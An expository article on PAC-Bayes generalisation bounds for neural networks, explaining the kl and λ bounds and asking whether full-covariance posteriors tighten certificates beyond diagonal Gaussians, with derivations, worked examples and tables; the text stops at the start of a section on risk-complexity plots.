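# Full-covariance, structured and normalising-flow posteriors in PAC-Bayes bounds

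## PAC-Bayes bounds and the usual diagonal Gaussian posterior

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on a predictor's error on new data, using only quantities computable from the training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The limit holds with a probability that the user picks in advance, say 95%, over the random draw of the training set. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions in the theorem, a prior and a posterior, though neither has to come from Bayesian statistics. The first such bounds appeared in the late 1990s, in work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and by McAllester.

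Neural networks renewed interest in these bounds. Older theory limits a network's error by the capacity of its architecture, and modern architectures have far too much capacity for that to work. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The best known upper bound on the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, was 26 million for their smallest networks. An error bound based on that figure exceeds 100%, so it is vacuous. Their PAC-Bayes bounds on the error were between 16% and 23%.

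They got this result with a very simple posterior, which adds independent Gaussian noise to each weight. Most later work has kept it. Whether assuming independence is a harmless simplification or a serious mistake depends on how the bound works.

### The randomised predictor and its two distributions

Ordinary training produces a single weight vector, whereas PAC-Bayes theory deals with a distribution Q over weights and the randomised predictor that Q defines. For each image it classifies, this predictor draws a new weight vector from Q and runs the network with it.

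L(w) is the true error of a network with weights w, meaning its probability of a mistake on a new example, and L̂(w) is its error on the n training examples. L(Q) and L̂(Q) are the averages of these over draws from Q. The bound applies to L(Q), not to the error of the single network at the mean of Q, which is usually lower. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) reports a test error of 5.1% for one randomised convolutional network on MNIST, the standard digit dataset, and 2.6% for the network at its mean.

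The prior P is a distribution over weights that the analyst fixes without looking at the data on which the bound is computed. The posterior Q is whatever distribution the analyst settles on after seeing the data. As Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues stress, no likelihood has to connect the two, so Q need not be anyone's Bayesian posterior. What connects them in the bound is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

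$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

where q and p are the two densities. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat.

To see what the KL term measures, suppose that only M networks exist, that P gives each of them probability 1/M, and that Q puts all its probability on one. The KL term is then ln M, which is also the term that appears in an elementary union bound for picking the best of M candidates. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) presents the whole theory as a generalisation of that union bound to infinite sets. Real-valued weights form an infinite set, and a single weight vector has infinite KL divergence from any prior with a density. Q therefore has to spread its probability over many weight vectors, which is why bounds of this kind concern noisy networks.

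### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound and its inversion

The tightest of the standard bounds compares training error and true error through the divergence between two biased coins,

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For any loss between 0 and 1, any prior P and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every posterior Q satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\;\le\; c,\qquad c=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

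Langford and Seeger proved the first version. The present version, with its small logarithmic term, comes from *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), which others cite as a 2004 paper.

The proof starts with a single network w fixed before seeing any data. Maurer showed that the exponential of n·kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)), averaged over random training sets, is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. The next step is to average this over the prior P as well and exchange the order of the two averages. The exchange is valid only because P does not depend on the data, which is why the bound requires a data-independent prior. Markov's inequality then turns the average into a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ. Moving from P to another distribution Q adds a KL(Q‖P) term, by Donsker and Varadhan's change-of-measure inequality. This last step holds for all Q simultaneously, so one can search through any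 number of posteriors after seeing the data and keep the best.

Inverting the inequality gives a numerical risk certificate, the largest p for which kl(L̂(Q)‖p) does not exceed c. No simple formula gives this p, but a computer can find it quickly because the kl keeps increasing as p rises above L̂(Q). Dziugaite and Roy used five steps of Newton's method, starting from the cruder bound L̂(Q) + √(c/2).

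That cruder bound is McAllester's classic form, and people still train with it. It follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², and is loose when the training error is near zero. For example, with L̂(Q) = 0 and c = 0.1, exact inversion gives 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, while the classic form gives 22.4%.

### Linear forms, and what minimises them

The kl bound is good for reporting and awkward for training. It is not convex in Q, as Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, point out. Their remedy was to weaken it slightly. They replaced Pinsker's inequality with the refinement kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), valid for q < p, and then split the resulting square root into two terms with a trade-off parameter λ. The result is the λ bound:

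$$L(Q)\le\frac{\hat L(Q)}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}.$$

It holds for all Q and all λ between 0 and 2 simultaneously, so one may tune λ on the training data for free. For a given Q the best value has a closed form,

$$\lambda=\frac{2}{\sqrt{2\hat L(Q)/c+1}+1},$$

which never exceeds 1. One can alternate: improve Q with λ fixed, reset λ, and repeat. Seldin's textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), still teaches this procedure.

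An older alternative comes from Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*. For a fixed β > 0,

$$L(Q)\le\frac{1-\exp\{-\beta\hat L(Q)-[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)]/n\}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Here β must be chosen before seeing the data, or from a grid with a union bound, which loosens the result. With the ideal β, the bound is exactly as tight as the one from kl inversion would be without the factor 2√n inside the logarithm. Since the right-hand side increases with βL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/n, minimising it again means minimising a weighted sum of the training error and the KL term.

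So both forms lead to the same optimisation problem: find the Q that minimises nλL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P), with β in the place of λ for Catoni's bound. If Q may be any distribution whatever, the answer is known exactly. It is the Gibbs posterior, with density

$$q^*_\lambda(w)=\frac{p(w)\,e^{-n\lambda\hat L(w)}}{\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim P}\big[e^{-n\lambda\hat L(w')}\big]}.$$

The Gibbs posterior takes the prior and reweights it, so that each weight vector loses probability exponentially in its training error. To see that nothing beats it, insert this density into the definition of the KL divergence and rearrange:

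$$n\lambda\hat L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*_\lambda)-\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[e^{-n\lambda\hat L(w)}\big].$$

The last term does not involve Q. The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when Q is the Gibbs posterior. Alquier uses the same argument to prove Donsker and Varadhan's formula.

By this identity, for a fixed λ, the λ bound for a posterior Q exceeds its minimum by exactly KL(Q‖Q*) divided by nλ(1 − λ/2), where Q* is the Gibbs posterior. The choice of posterior family, whether diagonal Gaussians or something more flexible, therefore determines how closely one can approximate the Gibbs posterior. Minimising the bound over such a family is variational inference, in which one approximates an intractable distribution by the nearest member of a manageable family.

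The Gibbs posterior is hard to use directly. Its normalising constant, which also appears in its KL term, is an integral over every weight in the network, and nobody knows how to draw independent samples from it for a large network. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, approximated it by lengthy simulation for small networks. On a two-class version of MNIST, they estimated a certificate of 10.8%, against 16.4% for the best independent Gaussian they could train. This suggests that there is room to improve on the independent Gaussian, but the 10.8% is not a certificate one could rely on, because it rests on assumptions about the simulation that no one can fully verify.

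For a fixed λ, the λ bound is convex over the set of all distributions, but Thiemann and colleagues note that it may not be convex in the parameters of a Gaussian Q. Gradient descent may therefore stop short of the best Gaussian. With any restricted family, a loose certificate can result from poor optimisation as easily as from a poor choice of family.

### The diagonal Gaussian

A diagonal posterior gives weight i its own mean wᵢ and its own variance sᵢ, with no correlation between weights. The usual prior is isotropic: it has some mean w₀ and the same variance σ² for every weight. For a network with d weights the KL term is then

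$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\frac{(w_i-w_{0,i})^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{s_i}{\sigma^2}-1-\ln\frac{s_i}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

Each weight contributes separately to the KL divergence, and its contribution has two parts. The first comes from the shift in the mean. Shifting the mean by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat. The second comes from the change in variance, and is zero only if the posterior keeps the prior's variance. Halving the prior's standard deviation adds 0.32 nats, and cutting it to a tenth adds 1.8.

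These numbers are small, but even the smallest single-hidden-layer network of Dziugaite and Roy had 471,000 parameters. If the posterior halved every standard deviation, the KL term would reach about 150,000 nats, nearly three times the number of training examples, and the bound would be vacuous. Their trained posterior had a KL term of 5,144 nats, or about a hundredth of a nat per weight. For the bound to be non-vacuous, most weights must have almost the same standard deviation under the posterior as under the prior.

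This family's advantages are practical. It needs two numbers per weight, sampling takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the KL term is a sum. A full covariance matrix for the same network would have about 110 billion distinct entries. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, says that people so often leave correlations out because such a matrix is infeasible to store and manipulate.

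### The recipe of Dziugaite and Roy

Hinton and van Camp introduced the idea of fitting a noisy network by trading error against KL divergence in 1993. In the early 2000s, Langford and Caruana used it to compute a numerical bound for networks with two hidden units. They perturbed one weight at a time to find how much noise it could tolerate. This method fails for large networks because a single weight among hundreds of thousands often has no visible effect on the error. Dziugaite and Roy replaced the weight-by-weight search with gradient descent on the bound itself.

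They began by training fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers in the ordinary way, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Twenty passes of stochastic gradient descent brought the training error to nearly zero.

Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior at the random initial weights w₀ from which training started, which is legitimate because w₀ is independent of the data. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector but not its predictions, so every trained network has an astronomical number of equivalent copies. Random initialisation breaks this symmetry, and if training does not restore it, the solution lies closer to w₀ than to the origin. Dziugaite and Roy report much better bounds with this prior than with one centred at zero. Pitas later examined the components of the method separately on MNIST and found that moving the prior's centre from zero to w₀ was what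 made a vacuous bound non-vacuous.

The prior's variance is harder to guess in advance. They chose it by optimisation from the grid σ² = 0.1·e^(−j/100), for whole numbers j, and accounted for the choice with a union bound. At their starting variance, this adds about 12 nats, which is negligible next to a KL term in the thousands.

The posterior starts at the trained weights, with each variance set to the absolute value of the weight. The optimiser then adjusts all the means and variances together. Two obstacles stand in the way of gradient descent here. The first is that classification error is a step function of the weights, with zero gradient almost everywhere. They therefore trained on a surrogate, the logistic loss divided by ln 2, which is smooth and never smaller than the classification error. The second is that the training error of Q is an average over random weights, which nobody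 can compute exactly. The remedy is to write a random draw as

$$w'=w+\sqrt{s}\odot\xi,$$

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is reparameterised noise. All the randomness now sits in ξ, which does not depend on the parameters, so ordinary backpropagation through w′ gives an unbiased gradient of the average surrogate loss for both w and s. A fresh ξ at each step suffices.

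They minimised the surrogate loss plus the classic square-root penalty for 200,000 steps. They then computed the certificate, replacing the surrogate with classification error, rounding the prior variance to the grid, and inverting the kl bound. They estimated the training error of Q from 150,000 weight draws, with a small correction for sampling error. Training can use any approximation without invalidating the certificate, because the final bound holds for whatever Q training produces.

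For the 471,000-parameter network, the randomised predictor had a training error of 2.8%, a test error of 3.4% and a certificate of 16.1%. Nearly all of the gap between the training error and the certificate comes from the KL term. The highest certificate among the other networks trained on true labels was 22.3%, for a network with 2.4 million parameters and a KL term of 8,558 nats. For a network trained on random labels, the KL term was 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous, as it should be when the labels contain no pattern to learn.

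### A worked example

Suppose a randomised predictor has a training error of 6% and a KL term of 6,000 nats, with n = 60,000 (the size of the full MNIST training set) and δ = 0.05. This training error and KL term are realistic, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a training error of 5.4%, a KL term of about 6,200 nats and a certificate of 21.7% on ten-class MNIST with a prior at the random initialisation.

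The logarithmic term is ln(2√60,000/0.05) = 9.19, so c = 6,009.19/60,000 = 0.1002. The certificate is the value of p above 0.06 at which kl(0.06‖p) = c. At p = 0.223, the two terms of the kl are 0.06·ln(0.06/0.223) = −0.0788 and 0.94·ln(0.94/0.777) = 0.1790. Their sum is 0.1002, so the certificate is 22.3%.

Repeating the calculation with either input halved, or both, gives the following. The last column shows the λ bound at its best λ.

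| Training error | KL term (nats) | c | Certificate (kl inversion) | λ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6,000 | 0.1002 | 22.3% | 30.9% |
| 6% | 3,000 | 0.0502 | 16.4% | 20.3% |
| 3% | 6,000 | 0.1002 | 17.1% | 25.7% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 0.0502 | 11.7% | 15.4% |

The gap between the last two columns is the reason for training on one bound and reporting the other. It costs nothing to close, since the kl bound holds for the same Q. (Catoni's bound with β = 1.5 would also give 22.3% in the first row, provided one had fixed that β beforehand.)

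Halving the KL term here lowers the bound by 5.9 percentage points, and halving the training error lowers it by 5.2. For small changes around the first row, a change to the posterior improves the bound if it reduces the KL term by more than about 900 nats for each percentage point of training error it adds.

With a diagonal posterior, one usually cannot change the KL term without also changing the training error. Wider noise brings the variances closer to the prior's and lowers the KL term, but it also disturbs the predictions. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with three different objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds. The training error ranged from 4.3% to 9.3% and the KL term from about 7,500 nats down to 3,700, yet all three certificates fell between 21.7% and 22.8%. Changing the objective mostly moved the network along a trade-off that the prior and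 the posterior family had already set. A better prior can improve the trade-off itself. After training the prior on half of the data, they obtained a certificate of 1.6%.

The other option is to change the posterior family. Dziugaite and Roy already suspected in 2017 that the diagonal family was a limitation: "Highly dependent weights constrain the size of the axis-aligned ellipsoid". The ellipsoid is the region that the noise in their posterior could fill. If two weights can safely move together but not separately, independent noise has to be small in both, and the lost width adds to the KL term twice, once for each weight. Dziugaite and Roy suggested finding small groups of such weights and optimising their covariances. Could correlated weights bring the KL term below 6,000 nats at the same 6% training error, or the training error below 6% at the same KL?

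## What weight correlations are worth: the full-covariance Gaussian

Correlated weights can tighten the bound only by allowing more noise in directions along which the training loss hardly changes. If each weight's variance stays the same, correlation increases the KL term. Both facts follow from the formula for the KL term, and for a simple model of the loss we can calculate exactly how much looser the bound is with a diagonal posterior.

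### The KL term with correlations

A full-covariance posterior is a Gaussian with mean w and a d × d covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries Σᵢᵢ are the variances of the single weights, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights vary together. Against the isotropic prior with mean w₀ and variance σ², its KL term is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\left[\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{\sigma^2}-d-\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sigma^{2d}}\right].$$

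The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances. The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipsoid that the noise fills. For a diagonal Σ, the formula reduces to the weight-by-weight sum in the previous section.

Correlations enter this formula only through the determinant, and Hadamard's inequality gives their sign:

$$\det\Sigma\le\prod_{i=1}^d\Sigma_{ii},$$

with equality only if Σ is diagonal. The proof is short. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation turns Σ into the correlation matrix R, which has ones on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of R are non-negative and average to 1, so their product, det R, is at most 1. Since det Σ is det R times the product of the variances, the inequality follows. At fixed variances, correlation therefore adds −½ ln det R to the KL term. For two weights with correlation r this is −½ ln(1 − r²), which comes to 0.14 nats at r = 0.5,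 0.83 at 0.9 and 1.96 at 0.99.

With an isotropic prior, the KL term depends on the lengths of the axes of the posterior's covariance ellipsoid, but not on their directions. An axis with a given variance adds the same number of nats whether it lies along a single weight or along a combination of a thousand weights. A diagonal posterior has to keep its axes parallel to the weights, while a full-covariance posterior can point its narrow axes along whatever combinations of weights the data constrain and stay wide in every other direction.

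### The best covariance for a quadratic loss

How much this freedom is worth depends on the shape of the training loss around w. The usual model is a second-order expansion,

$$\hat L(w+u)\approx\hat L(w)+g^\top u+\tfrac12u^\top Hu,$$

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues are sharp directions, in which a small step raises the loss a lot. Those with eigenvalues near zero are flat directions. If u is the posterior's noise, the linear term averages to zero and the average loss is L̂(w) + ½ tr(HΣ).

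Put this into the objective nλL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) and collect the terms that contain Σ:

$$\frac12\left[n\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{\sigma^2}-\ln\det\Sigma\right].$$

The derivative with respect to Σ is ½(nλH + I/σ² − Σ⁻¹), and setting it to zero gives

$$\Sigma^*=\Lambda^{-1},\qquad \Lambda=n\lambda H+\frac{I}{\sigma^2}.$$

If H has negative eigenvalues, this works only as long as Λ remains positive definite. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, the optimal variance is σ²/(1 + nλσ²h). The posterior keeps the prior's variance in perfectly flat directions, which adds nothing to the KL divergence. Its variance is smaller in sharp directions and shrinks further with more data. When the loss is exactly quadratic, the Gibbs posterior is a Gaussian with this covariance, so a more flexible family of distributions could not improve on it.

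Now force Σ to be diagonal, with variances sᵢ. The objective splits into separate terms ½(Λᵢᵢsᵢ − ln sᵢ), and each is smallest at sᵢ = 1/Λᵢᵢ. Subtracting the two minimum values leaves the price of independence in nats:

$$\text{diagonal gap}=\frac12\left(\sum_{i=1}^d\ln\Lambda_{ii}-\ln\det\Lambda\right).$$

This is Hadamard's inequality again, applied to the inverse covariance. The diagonal variance 1/Λᵢᵢ is the conditional variance of weight i under the optimal posterior, with all the other weights held fixed. Its marginal variance, with the others allowed to vary, is larger whenever weight i is correlated with any of them, so the diagonal posterior is too narrow.

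The best mean is the same for both families, so correlations cannot reduce its contribution to the KL term, ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ². If most of a network's KL term comes from the distance between w and w₀, even a perfect covariance matrix will not help much.

Pitas plotted the loss of trained two-class networks on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, along four random directions. The curves were close to parabolas, as the quadratic model predicts, out to the distance at which the posteriors in those experiments put their noise. This gives the model some support, but the evidence is weak because a random direction in a space of that size mostly misses the few sharp directions. The quadratic also describes only the smooth surrogate loss, whereas the certificate concerns classification error.

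### Two weights that matter only through their sum

Suppose two weights affect the training loss only through their sum, so that noise (u₁, u₂) raises the loss by (h/2)(u₁ + u₂)². If nλσ²h = 9, Λ has diagonal entries 10/σ² and off-diagonal entries 9/σ², so the optimal noise has correlation −0.9. When one weight goes up, the other tends to go down, and their sum changes little.

The table compares four ways of setting the noise. All figures are in nats and exclude the mean's contribution because it is the same in each row.

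| Noise | Loss term | KL term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each variance σ² | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| Correlation −0.9, each variance σ² | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.73 |
| Independent, best variances (σ²/10 each) | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| Best full covariance | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.47 |

From the first row to the second, the variances stay the same and correlation raises the KL term from 0 to 0.83. The second and third rows have equal training loss, but the correlated posterior has the lower KL term, 0.83 against 1.40. The best diagonal posterior must reduce the variance of both weights to a tenth of the prior's, although the data constrain only one combination of them. The best full covariance has variance σ²/19 along one axis and leaves the other at σ².

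The last two rows differ by 0.83 nats, as the gap formula predicts (−½ ln(1 − 0.9²) = 0.83). This difference is negligible for one pair, but 5,000 such pairs add up to about 4,150 nats, or 0.07 per training example at n = 60,000. The λ bound doubles this figure at λ = 1, so the diagonal posterior's bound would be about 14 percentage points higher.

However, a network with the certificate from the earlier worked example could not contain 5,000 such pairs. A correlation of 0.9 in Λ forces the diagonal variances down to σ²/10 or less, so each pair adds at least 1.40 nats to the diagonal posterior's KL term. Five thousand pairs would add 7,000 nats, more than the 6,000 in that example, so the network could contain perhaps 2,000 pairs. Giving those pairs the best full covariance would reduce the KL by about 800 nats and the training loss by 1.4 percentage points. If the training error fell by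 the same amount as the loss, the certificate would go from 22.3% to about 18.5%, a real improvement but well short of what a better prior achieved.

### Why correlation can seem to loosen a bound

Rotated posteriors, whose axes follow the curvature of the loss, have tightened PAC-Bayes bounds in experiments, including those of Pitas. Two papers from the University of Liverpool and its collaborators appear to contradict this. They conclude that correlated weights make the bounds worse.

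Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, began with the trained weights. For a fully connected layer they took the vector of weights going into each neuron, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, and averaged the absolute values to get one number ρ. They then wrote down a posterior in which every weight has variance σ², the same as under the prior, and in which the noise on the weights from one input to any two neurons has correlation ρ. With N neurons and M inputs, this adds

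$$\frac M2\Big[-(N-1)\ln(1-\rho)-\ln\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)\Big]$$

to the KL term. (Their lemma omits the factor ½.) The expression grows with ρ, and they concluded that less correlation means a tighter bound. For a layer of 30 neurons with 30 inputs and ρ = 0.175, about the average they report late in the training of one small network, it comes to 57 nats for 900 weights.

The algebra is a special case of Hadamard's inequality, so the result was inevitable once the variances were fixed. The weak step is the earlier choice to give the noise correlation ρ. ρ measures how similar the trained weight vectors are, which is a property of the posterior's *mean*, and it does not measure what noise the network tolerates. An analyst could keep the same trained weights, use independent noise and avoid the extra term.

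The follow-up, *Weight Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022), has a better starting point because it estimates a covariance from the loss itself. One of its two methods repeatedly adds noise to a trained network, retrains it for one pass at a low learning rate, and keeps the result if its loss is still close to the original. The paper then computes the "weight volume" det Σ/∏Σᵢᵢ, which is det R in the notation above and lies between 0 and 1. But it too resets every variance to σ² before computing the KL term, so the covariance enters only as a penalty of ½ ln(1/volume) for each layer.

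Both papers compare the KL terms in the first two rows of the table and leave out the loss term, which falls from 9 to 0.9. Someone who fits a rotated posterior is comparing the third row with the fourth. The comparisons differ, so the results do not conflict.

Both papers also report experiments that do not depend on the choice of posterior. In the earlier one, a training penalty on ρ raised the test accuracy of a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, from 87.1% to 87.9%. The later one found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, roughly doubled the weight volume of a convolutional network on MNIST, from 0.16 to 0.32. By the paper's own formula, that doubling is worth 0.36 nats. Similar neurons may well be a sign of poor generalisation, but that would be a reason to train networks differently and would have little bearing on which posterior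 to certify.

### One sharp direction, many weights

Correlations can help more than examples with pairs of weights suggest. Suppose the loss has a single sharp direction, with nλσ²h = 1,000, spread evenly over k weights. A full-covariance posterior narrows only along that direction, so its penalty is ½ ln(1,001), or 3.5 nats, for any k. For a diagonal posterior, each of the k weights has curvature h/k, and the total penalty is (k/2) ln(1 + 1,000/k).

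| Weights sharing the direction | Best diagonal (nats) | Best full covariance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 23 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 120 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 347 | 3.5 |

The KL divergence of the diagonal posterior levels off at 500 nats as k grows. In a real network many sharp directions share the same weights, so we cannot simply multiply this gap by the number of directions, but the example shows that a large gain would have to come from a few sharp directions that each involve many weights.

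In general, the best full covariance costs

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^d\ln(1+n\lambda\sigma^2h_i)$$

nats, counting both the extra training loss and the KL term, where hᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. The sum formally has one term per parameter. A flat direction contributes ln 1 = 0, however, so the cost depends on how many directions the data determine, and how sharply, and not on d itself. This bears on an old puzzle about PAC-Bayes bounds for large networks, which is how a KL term over millions of weights could ever be small compared with n.

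For models that are linear in their weights, this argument gives an actual bound. Let the prediction be f(w, x) = f₀(x) + J(x)w, a single number, and let the loss be half the squared error, capped at 1. Stack the rows J(xᵢ) for the n training inputs into a matrix J. Half the squared error is exactly quadratic, with nH = JᵀJ, and the capped loss never exceeds it. Choosing λ = 1 and the posterior covariance (JᵀJ + I/σ²)⁻¹, one gets from the λ bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

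$$L(Q)\le\frac1n\left[\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-f(w,x_i))^2+\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\sigma^2}+\sum_{\mu_i>0}\ln(1+\sigma^2\mu_i)+2\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right],$$

where μᵢ are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. The trace terms from the training loss and the KL divergence cancel exactly, which is why only logarithms remain.

J has n rows, so at most n of the eigenvalues are non-zero, even if the model has a billion weights. The bound is still vacuous if all n are non-zero and each exceeds 1.72/σ², because the sum of logarithms is then larger than n. If n = 60,000 and only 1,000 directions contribute, each with σ²μ = 1,000, the sum adds only 11.5 percentage points to the bound. A large model can have a small bound if its training examples mostly constrain the same few directions, so that the eigenvalues fall off quickly.

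The bound is not valid for a neural network that is trained and then replaced with its linear approximation at the final weights. The prior has to be a distribution over predictors fixed before seeing the data, and here f₀ and J, which turn weights into predictors, would depend on the training data.

One can also legitimately use the same Gaussian as the posterior for the network itself, because a posterior's covariance may depend on the data in any way. The formula for the KL term stays exact, since it involves only the weights. The formula for the training error no longer applies, so one has to estimate that error by drawing networks from the posterior and testing them. The quadratic model can fail badly here, because it gives noise as wide as the prior's in every direction that is flat at the trained weights, and such a direction may not stay flat that far out.

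### Equal convergence rates and unequal bounds

Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015) proved in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* that replacing the Gibbs posterior with the best member of a simpler family often leaves the rate of convergence unchanged. Even an isotropic Gaussian can be enough to keep that rate, which seems to make modelling covariance unnecessary.

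Write γ for nλ, and let Q_F be the member of a family F that minimises γL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P). With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L(Q_F)\le\inf_{Q\in F}\left\{L(Q)+\frac2\gamma\Big[f(\gamma,n)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac2\delta\Big]\right\}.$$

The function f limits how much training and true error can differ. Averaged over the prior and over training sets, exp{γ(L(w) − L̂(w))} and exp{γ(L̂(w) − L(w))} must both be at most exp f(γ, n). For classification error with independent examples, this condition always holds with f(γ, n) = γ²/(2n). We cannot compute the right-hand side of the bound from data because it contains the true error L(Q). The bound is therefore an oracle inequality, which is useful for finding how fast the error approaches the best achievable error as n grows, but not for certifying a particular network.

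Alquier and colleagues also give the exact price of restricting the family. The right-hand side for F exceeds the one for all distributions by

$$\frac2\gamma\,\inf_{Q\in F}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_{\gamma/2}),$$

where P_{γ/2} has density proportional to p(w)exp(−γL(w)/2). This resembles the identity for the λ bound, with the true error in place of the training error. Suppose that the unrestricted bound approaches the lowest possible error at some rate. Then F keeps that rate if it contains a distribution whose KL divergence from this target, divided by γ, shrinks at least as fast.

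Their main example is a linear classifier with d weights and a Gaussian prior, for which they consider isotropic, diagonal and full-covariance Gaussians. They assume that two classifiers with nearly the same direction rarely disagree, meaning that the probability of disagreement is at most a constant times the distance between their unit weight vectors. All three families, and the Gibbs posterior too, then come within

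$$\sqrt{\frac dn}\,\ln(4ne^2)$$

plus smaller terms of the lowest possible error. Under a further "margin" assumption, which holds when few inputs lie near the decision boundary, the rate improves to d ln(n)/n for all of them.

The four may still differ in quality at a given n. The proof bounds the error for the simpler families, and the richer ones inherit the result because they contain the simpler ones. Alquier's tutorial works through a similar case with a Lipschitz loss. To bound the Gibbs posterior, it replaces the minimum over all distributions with a minimum over isotropic Gaussians, then sets their variance to σ²/n, which contributes about (d/2) ln n nats to the KL divergence. The Gibbs posterior and the isotropic Gaussian therefore get the same bound, however much better the Gibbs posterior might be.

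Rates also describe behaviour at large n with d fixed. With ten weights and 1,000 examples, the leading term above is already 1.03, more than the largest possible error. A gap can matter at one n and still vanish in the limit, as the 5,000 pairs from earlier show. With ten times the data, the curvature term nλσ²h rises from 9 to 90, and the diagonal posterior's gap grows from 0.83 to 1.91 nats per pair. Divided by the number of examples, the total gap falls from 0.07 to 0.016, and at six million examples it is under 0.003. A gap that shrinks like ln(n)/n has no effect on the rate, but with 60,000 images it can raise a certificate from 18% to 22%.

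The same paper's experiments make the point more bluntly. Alquier and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to seven standard datasets with 7 to 180 input variables, choosing the settings by cross-validation. They compared a diagonal Gaussian, a full-covariance Gaussian and a lengthy simulation of the Gibbs posterior itself. These are the misclassification rates:

| Dataset | Diagonal | Full covariance | Gibbs (simulated) |
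|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 31.0% | 21.3% | 22.3% |
| Credit | 32.0% | 33.6% | 32.0% |
| DNA | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| SPECTF | 8.0% | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Glass | 34.6% | 19.6% | 23.3% |
| Indian | 48.0% | 25.5% | 26.2% |
| Breast | 35.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

On four of the seven datasets, the diagonal Gaussian is worse by between 10 and 34 percentage points, despite having the same rate. Independence is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A diagonal Gaussian with the same centre as the full-covariance one and very small variances would classify the Breast data about as well, though its KL term would be larger. The paper suggests that the diagonal family may be too small or that the optimiser may have stopped at a poor local solution, and the error rates are consistent with either explanation.

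## Testing whether the diagonal posterior is what loosens a bound

A diagonal posterior can give a loose certificate because the prior is poor, the optimiser stopped short of the best diagonal posterior, or the diagonal family is too narrow. Only the last of these is a reason to model correlations.

In the λ bound the three causes simply add up. Let Q be the posterior that training produced, G the best diagonal posterior and Q* the Gibbs posterior. By the identity for the λ bound, nλ(1 − λ/2) times the bound equals

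$$\underbrace{-\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[e^{-n\lambda\hat L(w)}\big]+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}_{\text{prior}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(G\|Q^*)}_{\text{family}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)-\mathrm{KL}(G\|Q^*)}_{\text{optimiser}}.$$

No posterior can reduce the prior term. A richer posterior family reduces the family term. *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations* (Ujváry, 2023) calls this term, after division by the same factor, the tightness gap. Better training reduces the optimiser term. A training run gives only the total, so separating the terms requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

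### Risk-complexity plots

Pitas ran the first systematic experiments of this kind, published at ICML in 2020. He first addressed how to compare methods fairly. Any method can trade training error against the KL term by changing the amount of noise, so comparing one certificate per method gives little evidence of which method is better.

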